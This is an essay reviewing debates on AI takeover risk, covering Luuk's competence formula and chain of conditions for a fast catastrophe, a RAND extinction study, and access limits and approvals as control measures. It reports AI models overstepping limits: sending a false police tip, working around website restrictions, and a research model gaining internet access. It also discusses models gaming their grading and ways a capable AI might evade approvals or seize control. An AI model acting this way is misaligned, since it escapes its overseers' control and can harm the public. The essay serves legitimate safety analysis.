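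*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, rejects the claim that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs. It also criticises the inference that AI resembles earlier technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. I think this criticism is fair, because an AI, unlike a power station, might look for ways round its operators' rules.

Institutions remain an obstacle, though. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), mock writers who treat AGI as if it could magically dissolve human institutions. An AI trying to buy a factory would need a seller, a bank and a court that recognised the contract.

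A lone AI lacks money, legal standing and customers' trust, but people might hand these over willingly. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without a mastermind. Such firms would have all three. This would be more gradual than a coup, but it could also permanently disempower people if they could no longer overrule the firms.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a less worrying path, on which very capable AI arrives as a large collection of services with bounded tasks. In this scenario, agents are one product among many, and competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. Agents have since become a major product, but companies can still use them for bounded tasks and leave strategic decisions to managers.

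### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk offers a formula that has room for both sides. He scores three things from 0 to 1:

competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

Competence here means how much an agent can affect the world. Intelligence (I) is how well the agent picks out the ideas worth testing. Knowledge (K) is what it can learn without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Control (C) is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.

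Each term stands for a way an agent can have an effect. It can discover something new and act on it (IKC), follow a known procedure, as a technician with a checklist does (KC), or simply be in charge (C), like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state. Luuk's example of intelligence without knowledge is Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and observations of the following two thousand years.

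Suppose an agent has a K of 0.5 and a control (C) of 0.1. If its intelligence (I) rises from 0.5 to 1, its competence rises from 0.175 to 0.2, or by 14%. If its control doubles instead, its competence doubles. Even raising I from 0 to 1 can never increase competence by more than half.

However, the formula itself produces that result. Luuk wanted intelligence to contribute nothing to competence without knowledge and control, and he chose the simplest expression with that property. Multiplying the IKC term by 100 would preserve the property, but raising I from 0 to 1 would then take the same agent's competence from 0.15 to 5.15. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and not a calibrated law, so it can't show that control matters more than intelligence. It does make clear that an agent with no control at all, not even the ability to communicate, has no effect on the world, so nobody would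 pay for such an AI.

The formula also keeps C fixed while I rises, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think a very intelligent agent would increase its own C. If the agent in the example had an I of 1 and used it to raise C from 0.1 to 0.6, its competence would rise from 0.2 to 1.2. The main question is whether it could do that, which Luuk discusses separately.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

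Luuk breaks the story of a rapid takeover into six conditions. "Fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

| Condition | What a fast catastrophe needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A superintelligent agent exists | Nobody builds one |
| Starting knowledge | It already knows enough | Vital details are secret, missing or unwritten |
| New knowledge | If it doesn't know enough, it learns the rest quickly | Experiments take months or years |
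| Control | It quickly turns knowledge into control of something catastrophic | Separate approvals, physical keys |
| Competence | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe | Luuk treats this as nearly automatic |
| Misuse | It quickly uses that ability to cause one | Its goals, or its user's, point elsewhere |

The two knowledge conditions are alternatives, so the chain has four uncertain links: intelligence, knowledge, control and misuse. If each had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance. But each probability must be conditional on the links before it, and one skill may help with several links. An AI that understands software extremely well might both learn quickly and gain control quickly. If that raised the chance of control to 90% once it had the knowledge, the total would be about 11%. Neither figure includes slow catastrophes, which Luuk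 deliberately leaves out of the chain.

Luuk describes three routes through the chain. In the first, something able to cause a catastrophe already exists and is protected by a narrow authorisation barrier. In the second, the decisive steps are purely digital. In the third, the AI has to invent something physical, which Luuk thinks rules out a fast catastrophe because experiments take so long, however well the AI chooses them.

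The link for new knowledge does look weak when physical invention is involved. One objection is that a superintelligence could reason its way to new knowledge from what people already know. Luuk answers that theories become knowledge only when experiments confirm them, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. But the example also supports the objection, because the prediction was right before it was confirmed, and an agent willing to gamble could act on an unconfirmed belief. Gambling works badly with complicated machinery, though, and the Moon programme's engines exploded in tests even though its engineers had excellent theories.

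If existing knowledge is enough, the outcome depends on control. Luuk accepts that an AI might manipulate people, but he argues that fooling one person shouldn't be enough where important actions need a second person's approval, an independent identity check or a physical key. This is true of well-designed systems, but finding out how many power companies, banks and laboratories have them requires evidence that the formula doesn't provide.

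A more radical objection is that every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk concedes that, if so, limits on access would ultimately be futile and only the AI's goals could protect us. He replies that the AI would have to find the flaw, have the information and permissions to use it, and act before defenders responded. These are real obstacles. Greater ability would make some of them easier to overcome, but defenders with good AI of their own could make others harder. Nobody has observed a superintelligence attempt any of this, so control is the step in the argument with the least evidence and the most disagreement between the two sides.

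Luuk makes an exception for purely digital settings, where tests run at computer speed, so slow experiments give little protection. He also admits that his safeguards can't stop an agent that gets past them and acts before anyone responds, as might happen with automated financial transfers. He proposes putting "physics in the loop" by making critical digital actions wait for a person or a physical key.

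### What extinction would demand of an AI

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether AI could cause human extinction. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate, and what an AI would have to do in each case.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI to cause, but they could not rule it out. People are so numerous and widely spread that a nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone. An engineered disease might kill nearly everyone but leave isolated communities, which the AI would then have to reach. Wrecking the climate would take large-scale industrial production without governments stopping it.

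In all the scenarios the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Only persuading and hiding are mainly matters of cognitive ability. The objective depends on the AI's goals, and the other two depend on access and resources. Today's AI falls far short on the last, because people supply its electricity, replace its chips and repair its cooling systems. A much more intelligent model in the same data centre would depend on people just as much, at least until it had robots or an automated industry to do this work.

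An AI that took control without causing extinction would not need to survive without human maintainers. Governments and companies already rely on millions of people who disagree with them, and an AI that ran a government or an economy could do the same. The RAND study is therefore good evidence against quick extinction but much weaker evidence against permanent disempowerment.

### Harm from models of modest ability

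In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

An AI needs no unusual intelligence to send a false tip, because it only has to fill in a form on a live website. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes other unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

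In a more serious incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier models now train without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

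These incidents were tiny compared with a takeover and should not be read as rehearsals for one. But they bear on Luuk's control condition, because they show that models well short of superintelligence already act beyond the limits their makers intended. Companies did tighten access within weeks. A 35-second halt is fast enough for most purposes, but it begins only when somebody gives the order, and in the police case nobody reported a problem for two months.

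### Stating the risk in four parts

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in March 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, gives the comparison they used: making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For a safety researcher, this means that a statement about risk has to describe a model in a particular use. It should report four things separately:

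1. Ability: how well the system does at the skills that matter for the harm in question, with the test setup stated.
2. Knowledge: what it learned in training, what it can look up, and what it remembers from earlier tasks.
3. Access: its accounts, tools, spending limits and permissions, and which actions need approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system's technical access can exceed its formal authority, so the statement should give both.
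4. Copies: how many run at once, how fast they act, and whether they can share memory or messages.

The statement should then say which of the four the safety argument rests on. An argument that a model is safe because it couldn't do serious damage if it tried rests on ability, and could quickly fail when a better model arrives. If the argument is instead that the model can't reach anything important, it rests on access, and a new software connection could undermine it without any change to the model.

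Suppose a company uses the same model as a chat assistant for its staff and as an agent with company accounts.

| | Chat assistant | Agent with company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model alone | The same model, with software that lets it plan and check its work for hours |
| Knowledge | Its training, plus what the user types | Also company files, customer records and notes from earlier tasks |
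| Access | Replies to one person | Sends email, changes code, pays invoices of up to $500 |
| Copies | 1,000 separate conversations | 200 agents that share a task list |
| The safety argument rests on | A person reading each answer before acting on it | Permissions, payment limits and reviewers |

The chat assistant affects the world only through people who act on its answers. It can still cause harm, because someone may follow bad advice, and reading an answer first helps only if the reader can tell that it is wrong. The agent uses the same model but acts directly, so the company should test it again in its actual setup.

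Running many copies can make the limits on access less effective. If each of the 200 agents takes 40 actions an hour, together they take 8,000. Ten reviewers who can each carefully check 20 actions an hour will check 200 of them, or one in forty. If one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, the company should expect a seriously harmful action about every twelve and a half hours, and the reviewers will probably miss it. Even with a $500 limit on each agent, 200 agents could pay out $100,000 in a single round.

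A change to any of the four parts is a reason to recheck the argument. The easiest change to overlook is a gradual expansion of access. Suppose the agents have paid 3,000 invoices without a mistake, and the finance director wants to raise their limit from $500 to $50,000. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, their true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That rate was tolerable when the limit was $500. The record also covers only small invoices, and fraudsters will put much more effort into a fake bill for $50,000.

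### Where the advice differs

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop anyone building superhuman AI. The great advantage of limiting ability is that nobody has to foresee how an AI would gain control. Luuk objects that if an AI is improving itself quickly, no operator could reduce its intelligence in time, and that if it is improving slowly, limits on access would work too. That objection applies to a system that is already running, whereas a ban would stop it from being built. Enforcement is the harder problem. Bostrom observed that a developer who limits an AI makes it less useful and leaves somebody else free to set off the intelligence explosion.

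Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point in their 2026 essay. Nuclear treaties are enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. AI chips are a partial equivalent of uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan think export controls on them cause a delay of a few months at most. Governments may also not want to stop. Thompson, an American journalist, writes that if the superintelligence argument is correct, the first country whose AI can improve itself might gain a durable advantage, which gives every government a reason to keep going.

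Luuk advises limiting access. This works against human criminals and against an AI with bad goals, and a company can test it today by checking what an agent can actually do. Its weakness is that a sufficiently capable AI might get around the limits.

Researchers who work on an AI's goals are trying to guard against that case. Good goals would protect people even if every other barrier failed, but it is hard to know whether an AI has them. If Christiano is right that training teaches models to game their grading, a model might pass a test of its goals by gaming it.

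Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want to strengthen institutions so that society can absorb shocks. Narayanan's slides recommend protecting a free press and fair labour markets, and warn that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments, making society more fragile. Stronger institutions would help against human misuse and a gradual loss of human influence, neither of which requires superintelligence. They would help less against something that happened in a week. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves attribute the US government's reluctance to invest in resilience to its rigidity.

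These policies act on different links in Luuk's chain. A ban limits intelligence, restrictions on access limit knowledge and control, and good goals make misuse less likely. Stronger institutions make control harder to seize and help with the slow catastrophes outside the chain. Since nobody knows at which link a policy would succeed, it makes sense to work on several, except where one policy undermines another, as Narayanan fears a ban would.

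Limits on access are the most practical of these measures at present, but they may not last. Luuk notes that companies face commercial pressure to give AI a wide range of permitted actions and to remove approvals that cause delay. His simulation suggests that this pressure grows as AI improves. In the digital setting, waiting for authorisation took up about four-fifths of the superintelligent agent's time but under two-fifths of the ordinary researcher's, so owners gain more from dropping the approval when the agent is more capable.

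A company might resist that temptation on its own, but that will be harder if its competitors give in. In a market of automated firms like the one Patel expects, a cautious firm could lose its customers to a rival whose agents act without waiting for approval. Approvals can also become a formality, with a reviewer clicking "yes" hundreds of times a day. Luuk wants governments to require separate approvals, backed by physical devices, for critical actions, and to audit the capabilities of AI systems with access to infrastructure. If the rules bound every firm equally, none could get ahead by dropping the checks.
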